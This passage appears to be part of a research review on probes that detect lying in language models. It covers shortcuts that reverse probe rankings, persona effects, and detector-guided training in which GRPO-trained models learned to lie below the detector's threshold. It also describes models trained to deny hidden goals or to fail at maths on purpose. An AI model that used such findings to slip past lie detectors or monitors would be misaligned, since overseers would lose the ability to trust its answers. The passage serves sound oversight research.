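- **Likelihood.** The model has just played 16 rounds of a quiz whose scoring rule rewards false answers. In all 100 test pairs, it then finds the false answer more probable than the true one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character who privately holds a false belief about a sum, and adds that the reply may agree or disagree with it. The false answer matches the character's belief, but nothing requires the model to give it.
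- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for a number in a particular kind of bracket. The correct number appears in the wrong brackets and an incorrect number in the right ones.

The table gives the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for six of the earlier probes and for a new one that the researchers trained to avoid these shortcuts:

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
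|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Apollo) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| A follow-up question (Did-You-Lie) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Paired replies (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
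| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that a detector tends to score honest answers higher than lies. The DolusChat probe's AUROC on the compliance test is 0.032, so a random honest answer scores higher than a random lie about 97% of the time. Reversing the probe's scores would raise that AUROC to 0.968, but would lower its AUROC under the shared persona prompt from 0.901 to 0.099.

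When both answers followed the same persona prompt, the instructed-honesty probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and the follow-up probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The presence of text that the model would not have written doesn't explain these falls on its own. Under the persona prompt, that text was the correct answer. When both answers followed the assistant prompt instead, it was the false answer, yet the instructed-honesty probe reached 0.819 and the follow-up probe reached 0.991.

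All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on compliance. The exception, a direction taken from the question "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.956 there, but its scores were already mostly backwards, at 0.196 on the original persona data and 0.000 on persona belief.

The results are too mixed to conclude that the earlier probes mainly detect disobedience. The DolusChat probe had the lowest compliance score, yet it did best of the earlier probes under the shared persona prompt. A model may treat putting a number in the wrong brackets and stepping out of character as quite different kinds of disobedience. The compliance test is good evidence that a formatting rule can reverse a probe's ranking, but it doesn't predict how the probe will handle role-play.

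### Why training on obedient answers leaves the probe's meaning open

Even a probe with perfect results on its own training data may measure the wrong thing. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows why with a small game. The system prompt tells the model that an access flag is 0 or 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite:

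| User | Flag | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose we train a probe to read the flag, using only conversations with allies, where the flag and the prescribed answer are always the same. Logistic regression uses only the activations and the labels, so training it to predict the flag produces the same weights as training it to predict the prescribed answer. More conversations with allies wouldn't help, because the two sets of labels would still be identical.

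With rivals, the two labels are always opposite. Write both as +1 or −1, and suppose that the probe adds up their contributions, as it did with style and falsehood:

s = α × flag + β × prescribed answer

For an ally, the two are equal, so s = (α + β) × flag. For a rival, they have opposite signs, so s = (α − β) × flag. Suppose one probe has α = 3 and β = 1, and another has α = 1 and β = 3. Both give 4 × flag for every ally, which is either 4 or −4. For rivals, the first gives 2 × flag, which ranks every case correctly, and the second gives −2 × flag, which ranks every case backwards. We can't tell from the training data which of the two probes we have.

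It also follows that, on conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC for the flag and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to exactly 1, so an AUROC near 0 for the flag means an AUROC near 1 for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to every rival in the evaluation. Across three training runs, a probe fitted only on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the flag at the last layer, which means it ranked the cases almost exactly backwards. A probe fitted on allies and rivals together had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The activations still contained the information, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

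Checking a probe on additional honest cases doesn't reveal the problem either. On Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu compared two probes, each fitted under one of two wordings of the instructions. Under the second wording, both were 100% accurate on new conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

The argument doesn't mean that every such probe fails. In two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the flag was, the probes fitted on allies still reached 0.815 and 0.969. The game is also very simple. The model answers with a single character and the flag is in the prompt, so a probe may just be detecting a copy of the flag. To check this, Jayabahu made the model work out the flag by comparing the sizes of two queues. The mixed probe was then at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, so it wasn't just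 detecting a number copied from the prompt. But no model lied reliably in this version of the game.

These probes read the flag and don't classify answers as lies, but lie detectors face the same problem when their lies come from instructions. If a model always obeys, "the model lied" and "somebody told it to lie" are the same label. With equal numbers of honest and deceptive instructions, on questions where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie, the two labels agree at the rate

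½ × [(1 − lying rate when told to be honest) + lying rate when told to deceive]

For Llama 3.1 8B, the lying rates were 11.8% and 68.8%, so the labels agreed 78.5% of the time. The 21.5% of cases where they disagreed could show which label a probe follows. Gemma and Qwen models that obeyed perfectly produced no such cases. A builder can calculate the agreement rate before training any probe.

The instructed-honesty probe is a more extreme case. Its honest and deceptive examples differ only in the prompt, so its label records only which prompt preceded the answer. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* interprets such probes as capturing an intention to deceive. That may be right, but a probe could also separate the two groups by recognising the instruction. We would then expect it to fail when honest and deceptive answers share a persona prompt, as it does, because the prompts no longer differ.

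### Training on answers that break the instruction

The remedy is to include examples in which the true answer disobeys an instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues started with simple true and false statements, some of them negated, about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. They then added questions with an instruction that requires the wrong answer. In one, the model is told always to answer "no" and is asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The label depends only on the facts, so "yes" counts as honest even though it disobeys the instruction. The models assigned more than 99% probability to the obedient false answers, so in these examples the true answer is also the unlikely one.

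On Llama, the resulting probe scored 0.980 with separate prompts, 0.976 with a shared persona prompt and 1.000 on each of the three tests. On the two Gemma models, it scored between 0.900 and 0.988 on the persona data and at least 0.988 on the tests. No earlier probe scored above 0.9 on the persona data in every case, though several beat the new one in some cases. For example, Did-You-Lie scored 1.000 on Gemma 4 with separate prompts.

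Most of the improvement on the persona test came from changing where the probe reads activations, and less came from the new training examples. An existing truth probe that read the last word of each statement scored 0.607 under the shared persona prompt. Reading the marker that ends the assistant's turn, with the same training statements, raised the score to 0.898. Putting the statements into chat format lowered it slightly, to 0.885, and adding the instruction-conflicting examples raised it to 0.976. On the compliance test, those examples accounted for nearly all of the improvement, raising the AUROC from 0.105 to 1.000.

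The perfect scores on the three tests are weak evidence that the probe is robust in general. Both the compliance test and the new training examples set a correct answer against an instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues say this result is unsurprising, because they designed the training data to separate truth from these properties. The persona results are stronger evidence, since the training data contains no personas.

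Passing the three tests doesn't guarantee that a probe can handle personas, either. On Gemma 4, Did-You-Lie scored at least 0.990 on all three but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt, so it must have relied on something none of the tests covered. The researchers conclude that further confounders probably remain, and these could affect their own probe too.

The probe's weakest results were on fictional personas. Under the shared prompt, it scored 0.892 on Llama's British wizard and only 0.693 on Gemma 3's. One possible reason is that the models were trained on so much text about these fictional worlds that facts about them are entangled with facts about the real one. The published scores are averages of 15 separate AUROCs, so they show that the probe ranks answers well within each persona, but not that a single threshold would work for both a flat-earther and a wizard.

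One clear practical advantage of the method is that questions about chemical symbols are easy to write and label for any model. Jayabahu needed labelled conversations with rivals, and someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may have nothing comparable. The persona data can't show whether the method also works on lies that a model tells for its own reasons.

### Role-play over a longer conversation

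Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single questions, but models often take on a role gradually over many turns. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that a very similar repair didn't work in conversations of that kind.

They first trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate correct from incorrect answers to basic science questions. When a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model went along, the probe ranked incorrect answers above correct ones. So they added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, labelled by which answers were factually correct, and tested the new probe on longer conversations, including one in which the model starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god.

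Over this conversation, the new probe continued to rank answers to general science questions correctly, but it began to score false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones. The model's own accuracy followed the same pattern, falling from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general science. An assessor who checked the probe on ordinary facts during such a conversation would find nothing wrong.

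The role the model plays seems to affect the scores more than the topic does. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun barely changed them, even though the model had apparently written the story. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they are conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the model under study took each side. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion one, so it may be stronger in larger models. However, Lampinen and colleagues used only a few conversations, and their probe reads the word "yes" or "no" rather than the end of the turn. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe might do better.

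A persona doesn't always change the activations this much. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters and ran a truth probe on falsehoods that each character would have believed. On their scale, false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Training the model on in-character answers raised the score of these falsehoods by only 0.05, and a deeper form of character training raised it by 0.12. For comparison, harmful training data that made a model broadly misaligned raised the score of false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28.

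Even so, with prompting alone, falsehoods that a character would have believed scored as less false than falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. This held for all 15 characters. Lies told in character may therefore be somewhat harder to detect with a truth probe.

Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's turn, so the model had not asserted them, but placing them in the model's own turn made little difference. The more important contrast with Lampinen and colleagues may be that Sturgeon and colleagues gave the model a role with a prompt such as "you are Darwin", while Lampinen and colleagues used several turns of argument, which also gave the model a record of having defended particular claims.

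### Separating knowledge from persona

If a persona can affect the score, a detector might make use of that. Al Zami and colleagues had models play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a *persona direction*, which can be computed without labelled lies. On Llama 3.3 70B, their best version had an average AUROC of 0.916 across six datasets, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on a single dataset.

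Part of this success came from the wording of the replies. For questions about hazardous topics, Al Zami and colleagues built a persona direction from characters who deny knowing things they do know. It flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest replies that said "I do not know". It flagged none of the honest replies that claimed knowledge.

To hold the wording fixed, they kept only the replies that consisted of exactly the same denial. Llama had given this reply to 78 questions it could answer and 112 it couldn't. The three main persona directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721. These scores don't clearly beat chance, since 2.5% of 1,000 random directions scored above 0.733. Random directions can probably score this high because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions and so differ in many other ways.

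They therefore built a second direction from what the model knows. An AI assistant wrote 60 questions that the model could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details about real places. The researchers put the same denials after every question, so that the denial was false in one group and true in the other. Subtracting the averages gives the *knowledge direction*. On replies with matched wording, the results were:

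| Model | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Level that 2.5% of random directions exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction beat the random level on three of the four models, though only narrowly on Qwen. Gemma's set had 34 lies, too few for a conclusive result. On Llama, an ordinary instructed-honesty probe at the same layer reached 0.779, which is not statistically distinguishable from the knowledge direction's score. Not knowing an answer also differs from being asked a question that nobody can answer, so the direction may partly track the kind of question rather than what the model knows.

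A test on models trained to hide the user's gender gave mixed results. The knowledge direction scored 0.861 on the Llama version, just above a random level of 0.824, but 0.440 on the Mistral version. Combining the persona and knowledge directions didn't solve the poor detection at strict thresholds. At a 1% false positive rate on each dataset, the combined detector caught 38% of Llama's lies, while the persona direction alone caught 47%. So researchers can partly separate knowledge from persona, but this hasn't yet produced a dependable detector.

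### When the lying persona isn't active

*Telling FIBS* takes conflicting examples much further. Its training set has 163,016 transcripts, and about three quarters of them end with an added question about the model's earlier answer, such as whether it was accurate. The earlier answer and the reply to the question can each be true or false, which gives four combinations. "Yes, it was accurate" is honest after a true answer and a lie after a false one, so neither the reply nor the earlier answer predicts the label on its own.

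Probes trained on this data could tell apart identical denials from two models, only one of which had the hidden goal it denied. The best-known result has an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on familiar data, the probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

The same researchers also trained a model to treat customers differently. When the system prompt says the user is an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about computing hardware towards a fictional company and denies doing so. With free users, it behaves like the original model. The probe's AUROC was 0.997 for denials to enterprise customers, and it flagged 94% of them at a 2% false positive rate. For denials of the same goal to free users, the AUROC was 0.75 and the probe flagged 2%.

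The low score may be correct. The researchers suggest that the persona for free users might "believe" it has no hidden goal, in which case its denial isn't a lie. But an auditor who asked only as a free user would get a low score from a model that misleads its enterprise customers. Similarly, the probe's AUROC on denials from a model trained to fail at maths rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the hidden behaviour. An auditor therefore has to ask in the situations where the model might misbehave, and may not know what those are.

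## What happens when answers are selected for low scores

The miss rates given so far come from answers that nobody had chosen for their scores. In practice, scores can influence which answers people see. A developer might discard each flagged answer and ask the model for another, release whichever version of a model gets the fewest flags, or train a model on labels that a detector helped to assign. Each of these is selection by score, because it favours answers that the detector scores low.

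Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Suppose a model writes 20 false answers to one question and somebody keeps the one with the lowest lie-detector score. All 20 are false, so that answer scores lowest because of something other than honesty, such as its wording or chance. The lowest score tends to fall as the number of candidates grows, even though the model is lying just as much.

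*When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a 2026 study of robot control, tested selection on another kind of internal score. The researchers used patterns in a robot model's activations, some of which had correlated with success in a small pilot, to score and choose between candidate movements. The chosen movements scored much higher than randomly picked ones, but the robot didn't succeed more often.

Selection can also work as intended, because honest answers usually score low too. If each of the 20 answers had a 10% chance of being honest, at least one would be honest 88% of the time, and with a good detector an honest answer would then usually have the lowest score. So selection can make a model's answers more honest or fill them with lies that the detector misses, depending on which low-scoring answers are available and what else the selection rewards.

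### From one answer to twenty

Take a detector that misses 5% of lies, and suppose that a model has written 20 false answers to a question. If the misses are independent, the chance that the detector passes at least one of the 20 is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

With five candidates the chance is 23%, and with 100 it is over 99%. But the misses may not be independent. If the detector misses every false answer to 5% of the questions and catches every other lie, the chance is 5% however many candidates there are. In each row of this table, the detector misses 5% of lies on average:

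| How the misses are spread | At least one of 20 passes | Two randomly chosen lies on the same question both pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of lies on every question | 64% | 0.25% |
| 20% of lies on a quarter of the questions | 25% | 1% |
| 50% of lies on a tenth of the questions | 10% | 2.5% |
| All lies on a twentieth of the questions | 5% | 5% |

The middle column is the average of 1 − (1 − q)²⁰ over all questions, where q is the miss rate for one question. The more q differs between questions, the lower this average is. If the candidates for each question are independent draws, the average must lie between 5% and 64%. It can exceed 64% if the draws aren't independent. For example, if the candidates varied so systematically that exactly one in 20 passed on every question, the chance would be 100%.

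A published miss rate is an average over all lies, so it doesn't show which row applies. An assessor needs several false answers to each question to find out. With two false answers to each of 1,000 questions, both answers would pass the detector on about 2 or 3 questions if the misses were independent, and on about 50 if they were fully clustered. Collecting 20 answers per question takes more work but measures the middle column directly.

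When misses cluster on certain questions, the detector never works on those questions, so scoring more answers to them doesn't help expose the lie.

This arithmetic applies to any system that replaces flagged answers automatically. Suppose the model always lies about a topic. With one attempt, the user sees a lie 5% of the time and otherwise gets no answer. With up to 20 independent attempts, the chance of seeing a lie rises to 64%. Retrying is much less harmful if the model lies only half the time. In that case, with a false positive rate of 1%, about 4.8% of the answers that pass are lies, however many attempts the system allows.

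Choosing between versions of a model by counting flags is also risky. Ignoring false positives, the share of answers flagged is the lying rate multiplied by the true positive rate. The detector therefore flags 1% of answers both when a model lies in 2% of its answers and the detector catches half of those lies, and when a model lies in 20% of its answers and the detector catches one lie in twenty.

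### Training a model with a detector's help

Cundy and Gleave studied a stronger kind of selection, in which the scores shape the model itself. Developers often train models on people's choices between two replies. People without the time or knowledge to check the replies may prefer a plausible lie, but reviewing every reply carefully is too expensive. The researchers therefore used a lie detector to decide which replies to review carefully, a method they call Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors, or SOLiD. They wanted to know whether this makes models honest or teaches them to lie in ways the detector misses.

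They simulated the reviewers with a fixed rule. A careful reviewer sees every flagged reply and penalises lies, while a cheap reviewer sees the rest and prefers lies to the truth:

| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lie that the detector doesn't flag | 2 |
| Truthful reply | 1 |
| Lie that the detector flags | −1 |

These rewards make the experiment a demanding test, since the best possible result for the model is a lie that passes.

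Besides the 5% of DolusChat pairs used to build the detector, 5% went to the final test and 90% to training. The rewards determined how often the simulated labels favoured the lie in a training pair:

chance of preferring the lie = 1 / (1 + exp(reward for truth − reward for lie))

This gives 73% for an unflagged lie and 12% for a flagged one. The original paper gives 5% for flagged lies, but its formula and rewards yield 12%, and Hollinsworth and colleagues also use 12% in their follow-up.

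The researchers compared two training methods. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model explores by writing eight replies to each prompt. A separate reward model, trained on the labelled pairs, rates the replies, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns from the fixed pairs without generating its own replies. Most experiments used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and some used Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Before this training, the 8-billion-parameter model gave deceptive replies to 22% of the test prompts.

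With GRPO, the outcome depended heavily on how many of the dataset's lies the detector caught. When it caught fewer than about 70%, the trained model deceived users on more than 85% of prompts. When it caught more than 90%, the model was mostly honest. DPO models stayed below 25% deception at realistic detection rates. Three of the trained models, each tested on 100 prompts, show the difference:

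| Training method | Dataset lies the detector caught | Deceptive replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The 70% figure is approximate. The paper's main text gives the change as 70% to 75%, but an appendix gives it as around 60% for the same kind of reward model.

### When lying should stop paying

We can calculate when lying would pay for a model that doesn't adapt, meaning that the detector catches its lies as often as it catches the dataset's. If t is the true positive rate, the average reward for a lie is

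2 × (1 − t) − 1 × t = 2 − 3t

The truth always gets a reward of 1. The expected reward for lying, 2 − 3t, equals 1 when t = 1/3, so honesty should have the higher expected reward if the detector catches more than a third of the lies.

The preference labels lead to a similar threshold. On average they favour the lie with probability 0.73 × (1 − t) + 0.12 × t, which falls below one half when t exceeds about 38%. By either calculation, training with the 57% detector should have favoured honesty. The average reward for a lie would have been 2 − 3 × 0.57 = 0.29, less than a third of the reward for the truth. Yet the model trained with that detector lied on 93% of the prompts.

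The gap arises because the model adapted during training. The detector caught 57% of the dataset's lies, which other models had written before training began. During GRPO, the model wrote new replies, and training reinforced the ones that the reward model rated highly. Lying earns more reward on average than honesty whenever the detector would flag less than a third of the model's own lies, regardless of how many it caught in the dataset. By the end of training, almost all the model's replies scored below the threshold. The detector therefore missed close to 100% of the model's lies, up from 43% of the dataset's, and the average reward for a lie was close to 2.

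The hand-written reply about the virtual museum already showed that false answers can score low. Here the model learned to give such answers through training, without anyone asking it to mislead the detector.

DPO gave the model far less opportunity to do this, because it saw only one truthful and one deceptive reply for each prompt. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the model mainly learned how often the labels favoured lies overall. With an 82% detector, matching that rate would mean lying on about 23% of prompts, and the DPO model lied on 15%.

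Training can undermine a detector, but without one, reviewers would have to check many more replies to catch the same share of lies. Cundy and Gleave consider 120,000 replies, of which 10% are lies. A detector needs about 3,000 careful reviews to find enough lies for its training, then flags another 15,000 replies for review and catches 80% of the lies. Spending the same 18,000 reviews on randomly chosen replies would catch only 15% of the lies. The average reward for a lie would then be 2 − 3 × 0.15 = 1.55, so training would reward lying. With the detector, the average is −0.4, but only if the model doesn't adapt. A model can't lower the catch rate of random reviews by changing how it writes.

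### Conditions that led to honest models

A high detection rate was the most important of three conditions that favoured honesty. It makes unflagged lies rare in the training data, so the reward model has few examples from which to learn to reward them. Among 58,500 training pairs, a detector that catches 57% of lies leaves about 25,000 unflagged, while one that catches 95% leaves about 2,900.

The detection rate needed for honesty depends on the reward model. When Cundy and Gleave used one that learned directly from the true rewards, the trained models became honest only above a detection rate of about 75%, compared with about 60% for the standard version. Better reward models may therefore require better detectors. But the number of examples doesn't fully explain the results. As the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of unflagged lies that this reward model recognised rose from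 35% to 55%, while the trained model's deception rate rose from about 25% to about 90%.

The second condition was the training method. DPO was safer because it limits exploration, but developers often prefer exploratory methods because they tend to produce better models.

Regularisation, the third condition, means penalising the model for moving away from a trusted reference model. The training maximises

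reward − β × KL divergence

where KL divergence measures how much the trained model's probabilities for its replies differ from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a detector that caught around 70% of lies, a β below 0.05 led to about 90% undetected deception, while increasing β brought deception towards zero. With a detector that caught about 90%, β mattered much less. At very low values the replies also became formulaic, which a human reader would probably notice.

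Regularisation helps only if the reference model is honest, because the penalty keeps the trained model close to the reference model even when the reference model is deceptive. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this by comparing their training runs and found that, in most groups of runs, the reference model's deception affected the final model about as much as the reward model's preference for undetected lies did.

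To reach a detection rate above 90%, a detector trained on different text may also flag many honest replies. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that the MASK-trained detectors on Qwen models flagged 43% to 67% of them. Reviewers who checked every flagged reply would then have to read around half of all honest replies, so the detector would save little work.

Giving every flagged reply a reward of −1 avoids the expense of careful review. Cundy and Gleave found that this worked about as well at moderate detection rates, but at a 95% detection rate, one model became much more deceptive. They suspected that penalising truthful replies by mistake had given the reward model extra information about the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't see this problem, even with a detector that wrongly flagged about half of the truthful replies.

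### A shift in the scores as a warning

Training made most of the lies score below the threshold, but many still scored well above truthful replies. Cundy and Gleave compared each trained model's scores with those of the truthful and deceptive dataset replies to the same 100 prompts. The honest GRPO model, trained with the 95% detector, scored much like the truthful replies. The deceptive model, trained with the 57% detector, had scores that resembled neither group.

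This fits the reward scheme, in which a lie earned 2 whether it scored just below the threshold or far below it. The labels therefore gave the model no reason to lower its scores further. The museum question shows the same pattern on a small scale. Three replies from a GRPO model scored between 0.000002 and 0.12, too low to flag at a threshold of 0.999, but all three scored at least 100 times higher than the dataset's truthful reply.

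An assessor can look for such a shift by comparing all the scores before and after training, not just the number of flagged answers. Suppose a model's answers are flagged when they score above 0.9. Before training, 4% are flagged and 2% score between 0.1 and 0.9. After training, none are flagged but 35% fall in the middle range. The increase in middle scores suggests that the detector no longer separates the model's answers as it used to, and that someone should read the answers in that range. An assessor who counted only flags would conclude that the model had become more honest.

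Lowering the threshold would catch more of these lies but also flag more honest answers. When 93% of a model's replies are lies, most of the extra flags will be correct. But the DPO model's scores had also risen, even though 85% of its replies were truthful, so a lower threshold would have produced many false alarms. A shift in scores is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how much a model lies. The absence of a shift is only weak evidence of honesty, because a process that rewarded ever lower scores might leave no gap between lies and truthful answers.

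Cundy and Gleave also recommend keeping a separate monitor that is not used for labelling. If the training detector passes a model's answers but the separate monitor's suspicion scores for them have risen, the model may have adapted to the training detector. This works only if the two monitors tend to miss different lies, which is another reason to measure how their misses are correlated.

### Larger models and a stricter judge

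Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the GRPO experiment with a closely related method on Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of up to 32 billion. The same β lets some models change more than others, so they adjusted β during training to keep the KL divergence near 0.15.

After training with detectors set to miss only 1% of the dataset's lies, the smallest Llama model gave deceptive, unflagged replies to 34% of prompts, and the largest did so for 14%. These figures count a reply as unflagged if it scores below 0.999, which is higher than the threshold used in training, so the training detector might have caught some of these lies.

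Better detection explains only part of the improvement with size. Before this training, the smallest models deceived users on about 80% of the prompts, compared with fewer than 20% for the largest. The result for the 405-billion-parameter model comes from a single training run per setting, but the trend still held at detection rates of 80% and above when the researchers left that model out.

As detection got worse, deception rose more gradually than in the 2025 experiment, probably because the penalty was different and the reward model was trained for less time. An assessor therefore shouldn't treat 70% as a general safety limit.

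The result of such an experiment also depends on the instructions given to the model that judges the replies. Both studies used GPT-4o as the judge, but Hollinsworth and colleagues gave it new instructions that also count misleading omissions as deception. They tested both sets of instructions on the same 200 replies from an 8-billion-parameter model trained with a 70% detector. GPT-4o labelled 57.5% of the replies deceptive under the old instructions and 74% under the new ones. A human who couldn't see either label reviewed the 33 disagreements and agreed with the new label on 28.

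Before training, the two judges were much closer on the same model, at 23.5% and 30%, and the human agreed with the new instructions on only 15 of 27 disagreements. Training apparently made the model's deception harder for the old judge to recognise, although that judge was not used in training. An assessor should therefore check a judge against human labels on the trained model's own replies, since good agreement on ordinary replies may not carry over.

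Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the rates of undetected deception barely changed when they trained new probes on the trained models' own activations. They ran this check because the detectors in both studies read the original model's activations as it processed the trained model's replies, and so might have been out of date.

We can also tell from this design why the scores fell. The original model's activations depend only on the text it reads, so the trained model could lower its scores only by writing different replies, not by representing the same replies differently.

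Both studies are quite artificial. They train on a single dataset and use a fixed rule in place of human labellers. Every training pair contains a truthful reply and a deceptive one, whereas real comparisons are usually between two honest replies of different quality. The rewards also don't depend on how useful a reply is. Every lie contradicts something in the prompt, so Hollinsworth and colleagues expect a monitor that reads only the text to do better than a probe here. Neither study shows what would happen with lies about information that only the model has.

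### Training on probe scores when lies earn no bonus

In the DolusChat experiments, an undetected lie received a higher reward than the truth. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model without this incentive. To reduce hallucinations (false claims that a model presents as fact), they used probe scores directly as rewards.

Gemma 3 12B wrote long answers to questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. One probe located the factual claims in each answer, and another estimated which were false. The model then had to keep, retract or correct each suspect claim. Other probes scored how well each retraction or correction dealt with the problem. The researchers multiplied this score by clarity and relevance ratings from the original model, and trained the model for 360 steps to maximise the product.

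According to fact-checking by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a separate model with web search, the trained model and the probes together reduced hallucinations by 58%. The probes also chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Only 10 percentage points of the reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of its answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The original model already achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same monitoring and inserted corrections.

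The trained model made an average of 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so it didn't achieve its 10 points by saying less. The reward probes also worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's.

Prasad and colleagues also tested selection without training. They had the original model write 256 corrections for each hallucination and used the probes to choose the best. The success rate kept rising with the number of candidates, and at 256 it was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when the model rated its own corrections. Selecting more heavily by the probes' scores gave better answers according to a separate grader, the opposite of what happened with the robot.

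The most obvious difference from the DolusChat experiments is that nothing made a false correction more valuable than a true one, though a false one could earn a high reward if a probe misjudged it. The training was also fairly short, and during it the probes read the activations of the frozen original model. The researchers didn't vary these conditions separately, so we can't tell which mattered most.

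This is good evidence that training on probe scores can improve accuracy, but weaker evidence about lying. Many hallucinations are honest mistakes, and a model that wants to deceive might respond differently. The measurement also wasn't fully independent, because Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied both the labels for the probes and the final grades. If the probes had learned Gemini's mistakes, its grades wouldn't reveal this.

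Developers have a financial reason to use such methods anyway. Prasad and colleagues estimate that rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with probes and would have cost at least $344,000 with Gemini and web search.

### Whether retraining the detector is enough

If training makes a detector less accurate, the developer can fit a new probe to the trained model. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that after a model was trained against toxicity probes, retraining the probes restored high detection accuracy, and using a varied set of probes from the start added little. Toxicity also stayed easier to detect when the model learned from preferences than when it was trained with another method.

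Retraining a detector is likely to be harder for lies than for offensive text, because it requires new labelled examples from the trained model and lies are much harder to recognise. In the DolusChat experiments, fitting a new probe to the trained model's activations didn't reduce undetected deception, but the researchers used the usual training recipe, not newly labelled lies from that model.

Hollinsworth and colleagues note that models in other studies learned to lower a monitor's score without giving up the behaviour it was meant to detect, though strong regularisation can prevent this.

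*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI Deception Team, 2026) argues that ordinary training should weaken probes less than it weakens monitors that read only text. A model needs its internal representations for many tasks, so suppressing them tends to make it less capable, and training usually puts more pressure on a model's outputs than on its activations. The team, from the same organisation as Cundy and Gleave, still says that research doesn't yet support using lie detectors as a general training tool.

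Its argument is mainly about whether a model will change how it represents deception internally. In the DolusChat experiments, the detector read an unchanged model, so those representations stayed the same, but the scores still fell because the replies were different. Stable representations therefore aren't enough to protect a probe whose score also depends on how an answer is written.

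## What a low score can support in practice

Whether a detector with these weaknesses is worth using depends on what the user wants to conclude from a low score. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one, and the two need very different evidence.

### The weak hope and the strong hope

Under the weak hope, a lie detector is one of several auditing tools. A detector that reacts to misbehaviour in general could still show an auditor where to look, even if it doesn't respond to lying itself. To test this, one team can train models to secretly do something harmful while another tries to catch those models without too many false alarms.

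The strong hope is that a detector can justify a confident claim about what a model believes. To test this, researchers need verified lies. They also need to know whether the detector still works when models are trained against it, and whether the models recognise that they are being tested. Cooney and colleagues didn't train any models against their detectors, so even good results would not have proven the strong hope.

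They still focus on the strong hope because the most dangerous models may be those that knowingly pursue a goal across many conversations. Evidence of such a goal suggests that more harm will follow, while a single harmful action could be a mistake that won't recur. But developers mainly want to prevent harm, whatever a model believes. A model could also have a bad goal without being aware of it, in which case its denial would be sincere and even a perfect lie detector would not flag it.

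The Institute considers the strong hope well out of reach. On GLM 5.1, a recent open model, the best detector that used a single layer and didn't read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of only 0.91, despite heavy tuning. To see what this means for a confident claim, we can calculate how much a pass changes the odds of a lie (the chance of a lie divided by the chance of an honest answer):

odds after a pass = odds before × miss rate / (1 − false positive rate)

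If the false positive rate is 1%, a pass can bring an auditor to 95% confidence that an answer is honest only if the auditor was already this confident:

| Detector and test | Balanced accuracy | Miss rate | Confidence needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single-layer detector on GLM 5.1 | 0.91 | 17% | 77% |
| Did-You-Lie on trained models | 0.65 | 69% | 93% |
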